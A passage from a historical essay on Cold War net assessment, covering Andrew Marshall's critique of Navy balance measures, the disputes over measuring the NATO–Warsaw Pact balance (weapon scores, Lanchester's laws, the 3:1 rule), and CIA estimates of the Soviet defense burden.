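| Shipbuilding capacity | From 1968 to 1972 the United States built 1,513,000 tons of naval ships and the Soviet Union 511,000 | United States |

The shipbuilding figures are a useful check on the Navy's claim that the Soviet Union could outbuild the United States, but tonnage is also a crude measure. It favors a navy that builds large ships, and it measures shipyards' output rather than their capacity.

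Marshall was equally wary of optimistic estimates. The Navy's charts showed the planned Harpoon anti-ship missile reversing the balance almost by itself. "If it is that easy, why didn't we do it before?" he asked. He also wondered whether the Soviet Union would do nothing in the meantime. The charts could not show how it might respond, because they combined American plans with Soviet trends.

He suggested replacing ship counts with a curve for each navy, showing how many tons of explosives it could deliver at each distance from its launchers. A missile's curve would drop sharply at the end of its range, while a carrier aircraft's would slope gently because the plane can trade payload for fuel. For antisubmarine forces, he proposed weighting each ship or plane by its chance of a kill in a standard situation, so that ten ships with a 0.1 chance would count the same as two with a 0.5 chance.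 This resembles the scoring formulas that analysts applied to ground forces in Europe, and the result depends heavily on which situation the analyst treats as standard.

Marshall also questioned how the Navy defined its missions. He thought the term "sea control" had become too broad during the long period when the American fleet had almost no opposition. At the start of a war the United States could not hope to control the Barents Sea, next to the Soviet northern bases, and would probably be wrong to buy forces for the attempt. He preferred narrower tasks, such as defending shipping lanes or protecting the ships that carried troops and aircraft to a fight.

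He also questioned the kind of war that many naval studies assumed, which was confined to the sea, so that only ships and naval aircraft could answer a naval threat and nobody bombed a port. Such a framework, he wrote, "maximizes the threat" and puts the whole burden of the response on the Navy. Intelligence on Soviet supplies suggested that Moscow was planning for a war in Europe of only a few weeks. In such a war, shipping might matter less than airlift, and most of the 120-day submarine campaign that the CIA later modeled would have come too late to affect the outcome.

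Marshall agreed that recent deployments were strong evidence that the Soviet Union now wanted a navy that could show its presence and project power abroad. The Navy's paper went further and treated working out the Soviet navy's missions as much the same as working out Soviet intentions. Marshall thought missions showed only long-term goals, and that nobody could deduce from them what Moscow would do on a given occasion.

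In a footnote he added a criticism that applies to worst-case estimates generally. People who say they plan against an enemy's capabilities rather than its intentions often credit it with capabilities it lacks, such as perfect intelligence or fully unified leadership. Bureaucracy limits what a fleet can do, just as missile range does. Some intentions, however, last longer than military hardware.

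Even after these corrections, the United States still had reason for concern. The Soviet Union had the easier role of "spoiler," since it needed only to keep the American fleet from doing its job, while the United States had to use the sea. Even an American fleet equal to the Soviet one might be too weak. The charts gave only relative trends, not absolute levels, so they could not show whether the two fleets were equal. Marshall rejected both the pessimism he often heard about the American position and the hope that Harpoon would fix it.

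The exchange also shows how hard it was to keep recommendations out of net assessment. Marshall was commenting on a colleague's draft, not writing an assessment himself, but he still gave advice about what to buy. He told the Navy that the wars it was likely to fight called for more numerous and flexible offensive forces, and that the country should look at whole families of new weapons.

### Two assessors, two answers

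Marshall accepted the Navy's conclusion, and may well have been right, though he doubted most of the measures behind it. Another reader with the same charts and doubts could have rejected the conclusion, and no rule of net assessment would have shown which of them had made the assessment properly. An assessor who thought the quality of antisubmarine forces was the asymmetry that mattered would have found the United States ahead, while one who chose anti-ship missiles would have found it behind, at least until Harpoon arrived.

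The founders knew that the method was unsettled. The 1973 study paper endorsed the analytical tools the government already used, but according to Skypek, Marshall had believed a year earlier that the methods needed for good assessments did not exist. He recommended "sustained hard intellectual effort." Skypek grants the assessor "significant creative license" over questions and methods. The process varied even within the office. The edition of *The Military-Technical Revolution* published by CSBA, a Washington defense institute, says the office conducted that assessment differently from its others, partly because it had very little to do with classified information.

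Apprenticeship makes net assessments harder to judge from outside. Schutte reports that Marshall's former colleagues call themselves members of "St. Andrew's Prep." They learned from him which differences to look for, so they may reach similar answers, and their agreement is weak evidence that those answers are right.

Net assessors also assume rivalry before they begin work, since, as Skypek writes, they see relations between states as inherently competitive. Someone who looks for advantages that each side could use against the other will usually find some, whether or not either government means to use them. The four questions Marshall listed in 1973 allow the answer that there is no problem, but they do not include whether the competition is worth having. His 1958 idea for trading inspections suggests that the same comparison of differences could help two governments reach an agreement,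 if someone asked for that.

Defenders of the practice reply that a fixed model would still depend on judgment. Its builder would have to decide which weapons to include, how to weigh them and which war to assume, and later users might take its output as fact without seeing those decisions. Marshall made much the same objection to simple force counts in 1966, arguing that they relied on an unstated theory of how battles would turn out. Bracken adds that most problems net assessment takes up have little structure at first, so it makes sense to use methods that don't need much, such as scenarios and considered judgment. He also thinks that big organizations often have no estimate at all on an important question, and that even a little thought is then an improvement.

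This is a good reason not to bind assessors to one formula, but they should still write down their choices. The Navy's paper used crude measures and doubtful assumptions, but it stated them, so Marshall could point to the missing submarines and ask what would happen if they were included. An assessor who relies on judgment can allow the same check by saying which differences counted most, which ones he set aside, and what evidence would change his mind.

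## The balance in Central Europe: how the choice of measure decides the result

Analysts of the balance in Central Europe did write down many of their choices, and those choices explain much of their disagreement. NATO's armies in West Germany faced those of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance with its Eastern European satellites. Western intelligence could count the Pact's divisions and tanks fairly well, but Western experts argued until the end of the Cold War about whether NATO could stop an attack.

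In December 1977 the Congressional Budget Office published *Assessing the NATO/Warsaw Pact Military Balance*, a study of method by James Blaker and Andrew Hamilton. They described a long cycle in which estimates swung between optimism and pessimism as events changed, with a "new pessimism" then in fashion. Major General Paul Gorman, who oversaw the intelligence agencies' estimates of conventional forces, discussed their work in 1979 in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*, then a secret journal. He quoted their warning that the brighter assessments were "optimistic only in comparison with the more pessimistic ones." Few of the numbers showed NATO clearly ahead, though some suggested a close balance.

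The result depended on whose forces an analyst counted, which of them, how he allowed for quality, and when he supposed each side had begun to mobilize. Gorman's article contains enough figures from the late 1970s to show how far apart the answers could be:

| What the analyst compared | Warsaw Pact | NATO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All military manpower, adjusted for quality | 3.84 million | 3.79 million | 1.0 |
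| Divisions already in Central Europe | 50 | 36 | 1.4 |
| The same, plus reinforcements and first-line reserves | 90 | 61 | 1.5 |
| Divisions scored by their weapons, CIA | – | – | 1.7 |
| Forces scored by their weapons, a Pentagon contractor | – | – | 1.85 |
| Divisions counted one for one, CIA | – | – | 2.3 |
| Medium tanks | 22,000 | 7,400 | 3.0 |

The even result at the top comes from Ray Cline, a former deputy director of the CIA. He counted every soldier in both alliances and rated each country's forces on manpower, weapons, supply and organization. His total includes American soldiers stationed in Kansas, who could help defend Germany only if they got there in time. The tank ratio at the bottom leaves out NATO's antitank missiles.

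The tank and unscored division totals (except the CIA's) come from John Collins, an analyst at the Library of Congress. In his figures, NATO's shortfall in divisions shrank from 33 to 29 between 1970 and 1977, while its shortfall in tanks grew from about 8,000 to 14,600. A reader could therefore cite the same table to show that the balance was improving or getting worse. Collins's manpower totals were also inconsistent, because they covered only active troops on NATO's side but included the Soviet Union's Category III divisions, which had weapons but only a fraction of their men in peacetime.

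### The missing figures for Blue

The National Intelligence Estimates on the Pact's forces in Europe did not compare them with NATO's. Some officials wanted the 1979 edition to include a comparison, but the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which works for the Pentagon, and the armed services blocked it, holding that only the responsible commanders should judge American forces. Gorman once asked a DIA office to update a chart comparing Soviet tank armor with the penetrating power of American antitank weapons. The office replied that it had no access to data on American weapons and that such "net assessment" was beyond its charter.

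The CIA had tried its own comparison in August 1977, in a paper by James Carson. He credited an American mechanized division with 270 tanks, but the one Gorman had taken command of in Germany a month before the paper appeared had 392. Correcting the figure would have made NATO look stronger.

Anthony Cordesman, a former Pentagon official, thought intelligence officers' experience also biased their estimates. Many had served beside allied troops and knew their faults, but they knew the Soviet army mainly through its numbers and equipment, so he expected them to underrate the allies and overrate the Soviets. Gorman granted some of this but thought the DIA had probably understated Soviet conventional forces. Gorman's best evidence was a set of naval forecasts, which only weakly supports a claim about armies.

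### Scoring weapons

Counting divisions one for one made the Pact look stronger than it was, because its divisions were smaller than American ones. The U.S. Army's answer was to score them. Each weapon first gets an effectiveness index relative to a standard weapon of its type. In one version, based on a poll of American military professionals, the index for a tank was

0.60 × firepower + 0.15 × mobility + 0.25 × survivability.

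Firepower was itself a weighted sum of seven comparisons with the standard tank, in which the chance of a kill counted for 59 percent and night-fighting ability for 3 percent. The analyst then multiplied each weapon's index by the number of weapons and by a weight for the category. In one set of weights for Europe, a tank counted for 64 in the attack and 55 in defense, while small arms counted for about 1. With an average tank weight of 60, a division with 300 tanks of index 1.2 would get 300 × 1.2 × 60 = 21,600 points for its tanks. The division's weighted unit value was the total for all categories.

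To make the totals easier to read, analysts divided them by the score of an American armored division on the defensive, which was 53,651 points in 1978. An attacking Soviet tank division scored 37,889, or 0.71 of an "armored division equivalent." In Carson's paper, the Pact had an advantage of 2.3 to 1 in divisions but only 1.7 to 1 under this kind of scoring.

The scores look more exact than they are. In one list, the Soviet T-62 tank scored 17 percent higher than the American M60A1, but the contractor BDM Corporation rated the two tanks as equal. The formula also treated a hundred rifles as equal to one tank if their points matched, though a hundred riflemen cannot do what a tank does. It left out radar and communications and gave little or no credit for training, morale and terrain. Gorman thought scoring worked well for following one kind of weapon over time or comparing forces in a local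 battle. He considered it weak for a whole theater of war, because the more categories an analyst added together, the more the answer depended on the judgments behind the weights.

BDM's Philip Karber and his colleagues tested the method on Marshall's old example, the German attack of May 1940. Their overall scores for the two sides were fairly even, with the Allies ahead in tanks. In the Ardennes, where the Germans had massed 45 divisions against 15, the scores favored the Germans 4 to 1.

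In July 1979 a Pentagon program-analysis office applied the same reasoning to a possible war in 1984. It calculated that a Pact attack with 89 divisions could achieve a force ratio of about 6 to 1 against one German and one British corps in northern Germany. If the Pact accepted equal forces everywhere else, it could reach 8.3 to 1. The office warned that these ratios did not predict who would win and should not be used to judge NATO's defenses as a whole.

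### Lanchester's equations

A ratio of forces does not show how quickly each side would lose them. During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations that try to work this out. Let B and R be the numbers of Blue and Red weapons, and b and r the effectiveness of each Blue and Red weapon. If every weapon can aim at any enemy weapon, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

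dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that bB² − rR² stays constant during the battle. The sides are therefore evenly matched when bB² = rR². This is the square law, under which a side's strength grows with the square of its numbers. If Red has twice as many weapons as Blue, R² is four times B², so each Blue weapon must be four times as effective as each Red one for Blue to match Red.

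The linear law applies when weapons fire into an area without picking targets. Losses then also depend on how many targets the area contains:

dB/dt = −rBR and dR/dt = −bBR.

Under the linear law, bB − rR stays constant, and a Blue force outnumbered two to one needs weapons only twice as effective to match Red. The choice of law also affects the winner's losses. Suppose 2,000 Red tanks fight 1,000 Blue tanks of equal quality until Blue has none left. Under the linear law, Red loses 1,000 tanks. Under the square law, it ends with √(2,000² − 1,000²), or about 1,732, so it loses only about 268.

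Weapon scoring multiplies quality by quantity, as the linear law does. If Red has twice as many tanks and Blue's are 1.5 times as good, scoring gives Red a lead of 2 ÷ 1.5, or 1.33 to 1. The square law squares quantity, so Red's lead becomes 4 ÷ 1.5, or 2.67 to 1. Scoring therefore overstates the relative strength of a smaller, better-equipped army if the fighting is closer to the square law.

The square law also explains why a local concentration can be so damaging. Suppose Red and Blue have equal forces of 1,000 weapons each, and Red fights Blue's force one half at a time. Red has about 866 weapons left after the first fight and 707 after the second, while Blue has none. Under the linear law, both forces would be wiped out. Neither law includes terrain, retreat or surprise, all of which mattered in 1940.

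### The dispute in *International Security*

In the 1980s scholars took up the question in public, often in the journal *International Security*. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in his 1982 article "Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe" that the Pact could not win a quick victory. According to Wikipedia's summary of the article, he thought a surprise attack was probably impossible and Pact mobilization too slow, and he expected NATO's defenses in built-up areas to halt an advance.

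Mearsheimer relied on the 3:1 rule, under which an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. Like Mearsheimer, Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution expected NATO to be able to hold, but he rejected the rule. The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016) describes a "roaring, multi-year debate" between the two men.

The Dupuy Institute also found three incompatible versions of the rule as it applies to losses. An attacker with a three-to-one advantage loses the same share of its force as the defender in the first version, the same number of men in the second, and a third as many in the last. If the troops on both sides are equally good, Lanchester's linear law gives the second version and his square law gives the last. For both sides to lose the same share, the defender's troops would have to be three times as effective as the attacker's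 under the linear law and nine times as effective under the square law. Two analysts could therefore both invoke the rule while making very different assumptions about the advantage of defense.

Epstein preferred to simulate the war day by day, tracking the ground and forces each side lost and the effect of each side's aircraft. In his model, a defender could fall back to reduce its losses, which Lanchester's equations do not allow. His approach still needed estimates of quantities that nobody had observed in a war between these armies.

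Posen (1988), in *Is NATO Decisively Outnumbered?*, considered command and logistics, which the weapon scores left out and to which NATO devoted relatively more of its effort than the Pact did. He argued that an analyst who gave NATO credit for this, and made reasonable assumptions about mobilization, would find the ground forces roughly equal. The argument is weakest on how large this credit should be. Starting from Carson's 1.7 to 1, an analyst would have to raise NATO's score by 70 percent to reach equality. If quick mobilization had brought the ratio down to 1.3 to 1, a credit of 30 percent would be enough.

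Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why NATO Needs a Conventional Defense* described NATO's logistics very differently. It reported that the Pact had supplies for 60 to 90 days of combat in Central Europe, while some NATO countries had only a few days' worth of critical items. Both accounts may be right, since NATO as a whole could spend heavily on support while individual members ran out of ammunition. In the RAND note *An Unfavorable Situation*, Thomson (1988) complained that people often claimed the balance was better than others thought, a kind of statement he considered "analytically without content."

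Eliot Cohen, who had worked for the office, answered the optimists in the summer of 1988 with "Toward Better Net Assessment." He objected that they had left out surprise, politics and Soviet doctrine. As his title suggests, the dispute was about what a net assessment must contain as well as the number of tanks in Germany. Mearsheimer and Posen debated this with him in the journal the following spring.

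The charge about surprise was partly unfair. Mearsheimer had considered a surprise attack and judged it unlikely to be possible, and Posen was open that his result depended on mobilization. But both made favorable assumptions about warning and about how governments would react. A model that starts with NATO's decision to mobilize leaves out the hardest part, in which sixteen governments would have had to decide whether ambiguous Soviet movements justified calling up reservists.

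### How much the assumptions were worth

A second Budget Office study appeared just as this dispute was at its height. Lussier (1988), in *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance in Europe*, used weapon scores as her main measure and ran them under three sets of assumptions:

| | Favorable to NATO | Middle range | Less favorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's delay in responding to Pact mobilization | None | 4 days | 7 days |
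| France | Fights | Fights | Does not mobilize |
| Poland and Czechoslovakia | Do not mobilize | Fight | Fight |
| Time to prepare the least ready Soviet divisions | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | 25 days |
| Ratio of Pact to NATO forces | Never above 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.7 after the first 15 days | Above 3.7 on day two, and always above 1.7 |

Most experts put the highest ratio NATO could withstand across the whole front between 1.2 and 2.0. By that standard, NATO was in a strong position in the favorable case and in serious trouble in the least favorable one. The middle case fell within the range that suggested a stalemate, although some northern sectors could face more than 3 to 1. Lussier noted that the method left out aircraft and support forces, which may have made NATO look weaker than it was.

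Lussier also estimated what it would cost to improve the ratio. New weapons for American divisions would cost up to $48 billion over twenty years and lower it by 2 percent. An additional division would lower it about as much for $41 billion. Ditches and other barriers along the border between the two Germanys might cut it by 20 percent on the tenth day for $5 billion or less, but they would also emphasize Germany's division. Moving from the least favorable assumptions to the most favorable ones changed the ratio far more than $48 billion of weapons would. Because she changed several assumptions at once, her ratios do not show how much of that difference came from NATO's delay alone.

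Her figures do support Cohen's claim that surprise and politics could decide the result. So does the National Intelligence Estimate *Warsaw Pact Forces Opposite NATO* (1975). It reported that Soviet planners expected to attack before bringing in large reinforcements from home, partly because waiting might give NATO time to build up too. The agencies could therefore no longer count on seeing 25 to 30 divisions move into Central Europe before a war. The director of naval intelligence thought even this assessment understated the danger. His counterpart at the State Department doubted that Soviet leaders would have much confidence in such an attack.

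*Mearsheimer's folly*, a later critique, makes the same point, arguing that Mearsheimer overlooked quick "grabs," limited attacks that NATO was poorly prepared to repel. It cites a 1980 warning from Francis Pym, the British defense secretary, that aggression at short notice and a short war would be "far more attractive to the Soviet Union." The two sides were partly answering different questions, since an army that could seize a border city in a weekend might still be unable to reach the Rhine.

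Politics could weaken either alliance, however. An assessor who assumes that France will stay out should also ask whether Polish troops would fight for Moscow. Counting only the doubts about NATO would produce a worst-case estimate, even if the comparison included both sides' forces. Similarly, an assessor who assumes a surprise attack should also assume fewer Pact divisions, because the Pact would have had less time to ready them. The worst case for NATO required the Pact to mobilize quickly while NATO hesitated.

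### The office's own view

It is uncertain which way Marshall's office leaned on Central Europe. One declassified clue is work by Karber and his colleagues at BDM under contract to the Defense Department. One of their studies, from October 1976, was labeled "Net Assessment Project 186," the same number as the 1973 order for the first national net assessment. Gorman does not say which part of the Pentagon paid for the study, so its conclusions can't safely be treated as Marshall's.

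The BDM studies' findings tended to be alarming. Between 1965 and 1977 the usual counts of men and divisions changed little, but the scored strength of the Pact's weapons rose by 69 percent and NATO's by only 42 percent. The Pact's advantage in scored strength was 1.85 to 1 in 1977, so it must have been about 1.55 to 1 in 1965. NATO remained ahead in only two of nine weapon categories, light tanks and mortars. The Pact had overtaken NATO in light antitank weapons and widened its lead in antitank missiles, which NATO needed to offset the Soviet advantage in tanks.

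Carson used a similar method and reported a similar ratio, but drew a calmer conclusion. He called the balance in Central Europe "not fragile," because NATO also had nuclear weapons and only a major change in numbers or technology would greatly weaken deterrence. He agreed that the trend favored the Pact, but he worried more about the largely unsubstantiated belief in the West that the balance had already shifted radically, a belief that could discourage NATO and embolden Moscow.

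Both papers looked at Blue and Red together. Carson's scores showed a smaller Pact lead than a division count did, and Karber's showed a decline that a division count had missed.

### What later evidence showed

In January 1989 the Warsaw Pact published its own figures for Europe, which gave it 59,470 tanks to NATO's 30,690. That ratio of 1.9 to 1 is lower than Collins's 3 to 1, but it covers a much larger area than Central Europe. The Pact had thus confirmed its large lead in tanks.

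More evidence about the Pact's readiness and plans came out after the communist governments fell. West German officers who took over the East German army in 1990 learned that it had kept 85 percent of its troops on duty at all times. The historian Petr Luňák published a 1964 Czechoslovak war plan that called for the country's army to be driving toward Lyon by about the ninth day. In 2005 the Polish government released maps from a 1979 exercise in which Pact forces advanced to the Rhine in about a week.

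This supports Cohen's view that an assessment had to take Soviet doctrine seriously. The Pact's officers planned a fast offensive, and some of their forward units were ready to move at short notice. But both plans assumed that NATO would attack first and that the two sides would use nuclear weapons early. The plans are therefore poor evidence about the non-nuclear war that Cohen and the optimists were arguing over, and they do not show that Soviet leaders wanted any war.

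Readiness was much lower farther from the front. The 1975 Estimate had already reported substantial shortages in some units in the Soviet Union. According to a published Soviet account, a considerable majority of divisions were below full readiness, and using them would have required mobilizing about two million people. The 25 days Lussier assumed therefore look demanding, though the account does not show how long mobilization would have taken. The loyalty of the Eastern European armies is harder to judge. In 1989 the Polish, Czechoslovak and East German governments gave up power without their armies fighting to save them, but the same soldiers might have behaved differently in a war.

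In Central Europe, looking at both sides lowered the estimate of the Pact's advantage. The ratio was 2.3 to 1 in Carson's division count and 1.7 to 1 in his scores, while Posen's account had the two sides roughly equal. The comparison did not settle whether NATO could hold, because that depended on warning, allies and where the Pact massed its forces. The dispute moved to those assumptions, which was better than arguing about how many divisions the Pact had. An official who wanted a more alarming ratio could still get one by assuming a longer NATO delay, but others could see that assumption and ask him to justify it.

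## The cost of the Soviet military effort

Analysts of the balance in Central Europe assigned points to tanks and riflemen so that they could add them together. Money can also serve as a shared unit, and it can cover a country's whole military effort, from missiles to boots. The CIA regularly estimated what the Soviet effort cost. In an internal memorandum, it described its comparison of that cost with American spending as one of the products that the Pentagon and Congress requested most often.

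In September 1975 Marshall sent a critique of these estimates to Richard Kaufman of Congress's Joint Economic Committee. The paper (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1975) separates two questions that people often confused: how large the Soviet effort was compared with the American one, which Marshall called "sizing," and how heavily that effort weighed on Soviet society. Analysts usually expressed the second as the defense burden, military spending as a share of a country's total output. Sizing requires valuing both countries' forces at the same prices, while measuring the burden requires each country's own prices, because they are supposed to show what its people gave up.

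### Pricing the forces item by item

The CIA developed its own measures of the Soviet economy because Soviet statistics were "too few and too flawed" to use directly, according to *Watching the Bear*, a CIA retrospective on its Soviet analysis. To estimate the cost of the military, analysts listed everything they could identify in the Soviet forces in a given year, including people, ships, aircraft and bases, and put a price on each item.

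CIA analysts first estimated the Soviet effort in dollars. For personnel, they multiplied the number of people in each Soviet service by what the matching American service spent per person on pay, allowances and food. For most major weapons, they used formulas to estimate, from a weapon's physical features and performance, what an American firm would charge to build it. The CIA's *Soviet and US Defense Activities 1970-79* describes the total as the cost of producing and manning a force of the same size and with the same weapons in the United States, and operating it as the Soviet Union did. The CIA acknowledged in 1977 that such dollar estimates did not measure what the Soviet Union actually spent.

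For the ruble estimate, analysts had enough Soviet data to price personnel, construction and research directly in rubles. They had to estimate weapons and many running costs in dollars first, then convert them using a different ruble-dollar ratio for each kind of item. A low ratio meant they thought Soviet factories made that item efficiently.

The ratio of dollars to rubles varied with the type of military spending. In *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967), Richard Helms, then director of the CIA, put that year's spending on Moscow's missile defenses at 100 million rubles, or $165 million, and spending on interceptor aircraft at 300 million rubles, or $720 million. The interceptors therefore cost three times as much as the missile defenses in rubles, but more than four times as much in dollars.

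The two estimates were not independent. If analysts missed a division, both totals came out too low, though an error about the efficiency of Soviet shipyards affected only the ruble total.

### Why two sets of prices give two answers

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of prices can matter. Red has many soldiers and few aircraft, while Blue has few soldiers and many aircraft. At Blue's prices, a soldier costs $20,000 and an aircraft costs $20 million. At Red's prices, a soldier costs 2,000 rubles and an aircraft costs 20 million rubles.

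| | Red | Blue | Red ÷ Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 4 million | 2 million | 2.00 |
| Aircraft | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.50 |
| Total cost at Blue's prices | $100 billion | $80 billion | 1.25 |
| Total cost at Red's prices | 28 billion rubles | 44 billion rubles | 0.64 |

Red outspends Blue by 25 percent at Blue's prices and spends 36 percent less at its own. The forces are the same in both rows, and neither calculation contains a mistake. Each total ratio is a weighted average of the ratio for soldiers and the ratio for aircraft:

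Red ÷ Blue = w × 2 + (1 − w) × 0.5,

where w is the share of Blue's total cost that goes to soldiers. At Blue's prices, soldiers account for half of that cost, so the ratio is 1.25. At Red's prices they account for only a eleventh, and the ratio falls to 0.64. Red comes out ahead whenever w is more than a third.

Economists call this the index number problem. Each side tends to look larger in the other side's prices, because countries generally use a lot of whatever is cheap for them. Red has a large army partly because its conscripts cost little, and Blue's prices value each of them at a high wage. A common compromise is the geometric mean of the two ratios, here √(1.25 × 0.64), or about 0.89, although it doesn't correspond to prices that any country pays.

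A change in one side's pay can also widen the gap. If Blue ends conscription and has to pay its soldiers $30,000, Red's cost at Blue's prices rises to $140 billion and Blue's own cost rises to $100 billion. Red's lead grows from 25 to 40 percent, although neither side has added a soldier or an aircraft.

The World Bank economist Yuri Dikhanov, commenting on a study of the CIA's estimates of the Soviet economy, thought that this problem could affect a comparison considerably more than errors in the basic data, including hidden military spending. The problem also affected estimates of the defense burden. *Many Burdens of Defense*, an article in the CIA's journal, lists two figures that people had used for the Soviet burden, about 8 percent of output in ruble prices and 11 percent in dollar prices. Marshall accepted only ruble prices for measuring the burden, because dollar prices cannot show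 what Soviet citizens gave up.

### Marshall's case against the CIA

The CIA's ruble estimates in the early 1970s put the Soviet defense burden at 6 to 8 percent. In his 1975 paper, Marshall wrote that 10 to 20 percent was more likely. His main objection was that the CIA had assumed Soviet arms factories were unusually efficient and had therefore used ruble-dollar ratios that were too low. The agency's own analysts had just found evidence of this in unclassified Soviet publications on shipping costs. The large Soviet surface warships, not counting their weapons and electronics, cost more than twice as many rubles as the CIA had estimated.

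New intelligence also suggested that actual and planned Soviet defense spending in several years had been about double the CIA's ruble estimates. Some of the difference came from categories the agency had left out for lack of information, but Marshall reported that the rest was too large to explain this way.

He also thought Soviet prices hid part of the cost. The military got the best scientists in many fields, and their wages only partly reflected this. The education ministry paid for the 75,000 to 100,000 instructors who prepared teenagers for military service. Soviet forces in East Asia, many of them in remote country near the Chinese border, cost at least 1.5 times as much as similar forces elsewhere in the Soviet Union, and perhaps twice as much.

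Marshall thought the dollar estimates were too low as well. A recent review had found that the CIA undercounted Soviet military personnel by about 600,000. Newer Soviet weapons were also more complex than analysts had expected, and a few, such as the BMP infantry vehicle, would have cost far more to build in the United States than their closest American counterparts. He concluded that the Soviet Union had outspent the United States every year since 1971, and by at least 20 percent in 1974. In the covering letter, he wrote that nobody could still regard Soviet forces as large but second-rate.

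In 1975 the head of the office argued that the intelligence agencies had underestimated the Soviet effort. Almost all of his corrections raised the estimate. He mentioned facts that pointed the other way, such as that Soviet troops spent time harvesting crops and that some Soviet equipment Americans had obtained was simpler than they had assumed. But he did not estimate how much these facts would lower the estimate. He cautioned that the totals compared the resources going into the two military establishments and did not show how well either one used them. A comparison of budgets includes both Blue and Red but leaves out how their forces would interact, so it is only one input to a net assessment.

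In later years Marshall also argued that the Soviet economy was smaller than the CIA believed. Even if the estimate of military spending stayed the same, a smaller economy would raise the burden, meaning the share of output spent on the military. If analysts put military spending at 14 out of a total output of 100, but output is actually 70, the burden is 20 percent instead of 14. The forces are the same size in either case, but the smaller economy has less with which to expand them.

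### The revision of 1976

In May 1976 the CIA published new ruble estimates that raised the burden to 11 to 13 percent. The range of estimates from those years shows how far official opinion moved:

| Estimate | Soviet defense burden |
|---|---|
| CIA, before the revision | 6–8% |
| Marshall, September 1975 | 10–20% |
| Daniel Graham, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) until 1975 | 15% |
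| CIA, May 1976 | 11–13% |
| CIA, for the early 1980s | about 14% |

The new range fell within Marshall's, which supports his judgment. However, he had seen some of the new evidence in advance, and the CIA itself had done the study of ship costs. Graham had agreed in congressional testimony that the Soviet Union had consistently spent 15 percent and that the earlier estimates had been wrong.

The revision mainly changed the CIA's estimates of the ruble prices of Soviet weapons. The CIA now thought that producing the forces it had already counted took about twice as much of Soviet industry's resources as it had previously assumed. The revision by itself was no reason to expect a stronger Soviet attack. Corrections to the count of forces, such as the additional 600,000 personnel, were separate.

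*The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets*, a press article, reports that the agency's earlier figures had shown the burden falling from about 12 percent in the mid-1950s to about 6 percent in the mid-1970s, and that the revised figures showed no such decline. The agency also doubled its estimate of the share of military spending that went to weapons and construction, to 40 percent. Because its estimate of total spending had doubled too, its estimate of spending on these items quadrupled. The finding about warships, a doubling for one part of one kind of weapon, explains only some of that increase, so critics had reason to ask what else had been wrong.

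Using the new price estimates, the CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* (1977) put spending growth at 4 to 5 percent a year, from 40 to 45 billion rubles in 1970 to 52 to 57 billion in 1976. Doubling the estimated price of every weapon does not change the growth rate, so the revision was not evidence that Soviet spending had accelerated.

### How officials read a heavy burden

A high military burden can suggest that a government is willing to make its people poorer to gain military power, or that it cannot keep up the effort for long. Marshall had both possibilities in mind in 1975, when he asked whether the United States or the Soviet Union would be unable to sustain its burden.

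Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld presented the revised estimate of the Soviet defense burden as a sign of Soviet strength. *U.S. Defense Perspectives Fiscal Year 1978* (Rumsfeld, 1977) listed "economic burden" with troops and weapons as an indicator of Soviet military power, and contrasted the Soviet 11 to 13 percent of GNP with about 5 percent for the United States. The preceding chart gave the Soviet effort in dollars, which had grown from $104 billion in 1964 to $149 billion in 1976, or about 3 percent a year after inflation. Rumsfeld explained that the dollar figures showed what the Soviet programs would have cost the United States, not what Moscow spent. But he used both measures to argue for larger American defense budgets, and did not mention that the Soviet Union was a less efficient rival if it paid more rubles for the same tank. The outside experts of Team B also used the revision.

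American officials who favored programs meant to strain the Soviet budget relied on the opposite reading. By 1988 the CIA and the DIA were reporting signs of strain. They told Congress that Moscow seemed to want arms control agreements that would let it spend less on defense, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Reports Soviet Decline in Economy*. They expected Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's civilian goals to require some resources from the defense sector, but they did not expect weapons production to suffer for at least the next few years.

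Both readings depend on what Soviet leaders knew and wanted. If official prices hid the real cost of tanks from American analysts, they may have hidden it from the Politburo too, in which case the size of the sacrifice would not reveal the leaders' intentions. The reading of a rival near its limits is also uncertain, because Soviet leaders might have seen little to gain from cuts even if the burden was heavy. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* warned that the Soviet system made it hard to use resources efficiently once the military released them. Marshall pointed out that the burden could also feel heavier while the percentage stayed the same, if leaders increasingly wanted civilian goods that they could not get. He thought that claims that the burden was great or small would not be persuasive until someone understood these perceptions better.

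### The flat years

Rumsfeld had written in January 1977 that the growth of Soviet spending appeared to be accelerating, but it was about to slow or had already begun to. In the fall of 1983 the CIA told the Joint Economic Committee that growth had fallen sharply since the mid-1970s and that weapons purchases had been nearly flat. A confidential NATO study reached a similar conclusion a few months later. Mather's *N.A.T.O. finds Soviet defence budget low* reported that the study put growth since 1976 at 2 to 2.5 percent a year, less than half the rate Western governments had supposed. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reported that by 1986 the CIA and the DIA agreed that growth had slowed from 4 percent a year in the previous decade to 2 percent a year for 1974 to 1985. Weapons purchases had grown by only 1 percent a year for most of that time.

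An analyst who projected in 1976 that total Soviet military spending would grow 4 percent a year would have overestimated the 1983 total by about 15 percent if the true rate was 2 percent. The error was honest as long as there was no evidence of a slowdown. An official who knew of the new estimates and still cited rapid growth after 1983 would have been inflating the threat. Marshall had called the general trend the reliable part of the CIA's dollar estimates, but he was writing about the years up to 1974.

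The CIA worried that people would make too much of the slowdown. On October 14, 1983, an official who had testified to the committee was preparing an unclassified version of the testimony. In a covering note, the CIA's *Sanitized Version of Paper Given to Joint Economic Committee* (1983), he asked for a paragraph or two on what Soviet forces could do, so that readers would see the spending trend in context. When the committee released later testimony in February 1985, the agency issued a press release the next day, headed "CIA Analysis Shows Soviet Defense Spending Exceeds That of U.S." In it, the CIA (1985) complained that the released material gave a "narrow view" and listed the weapons that each side had received from 1977 through 1983:

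| Weapons received, 1977–1983 | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
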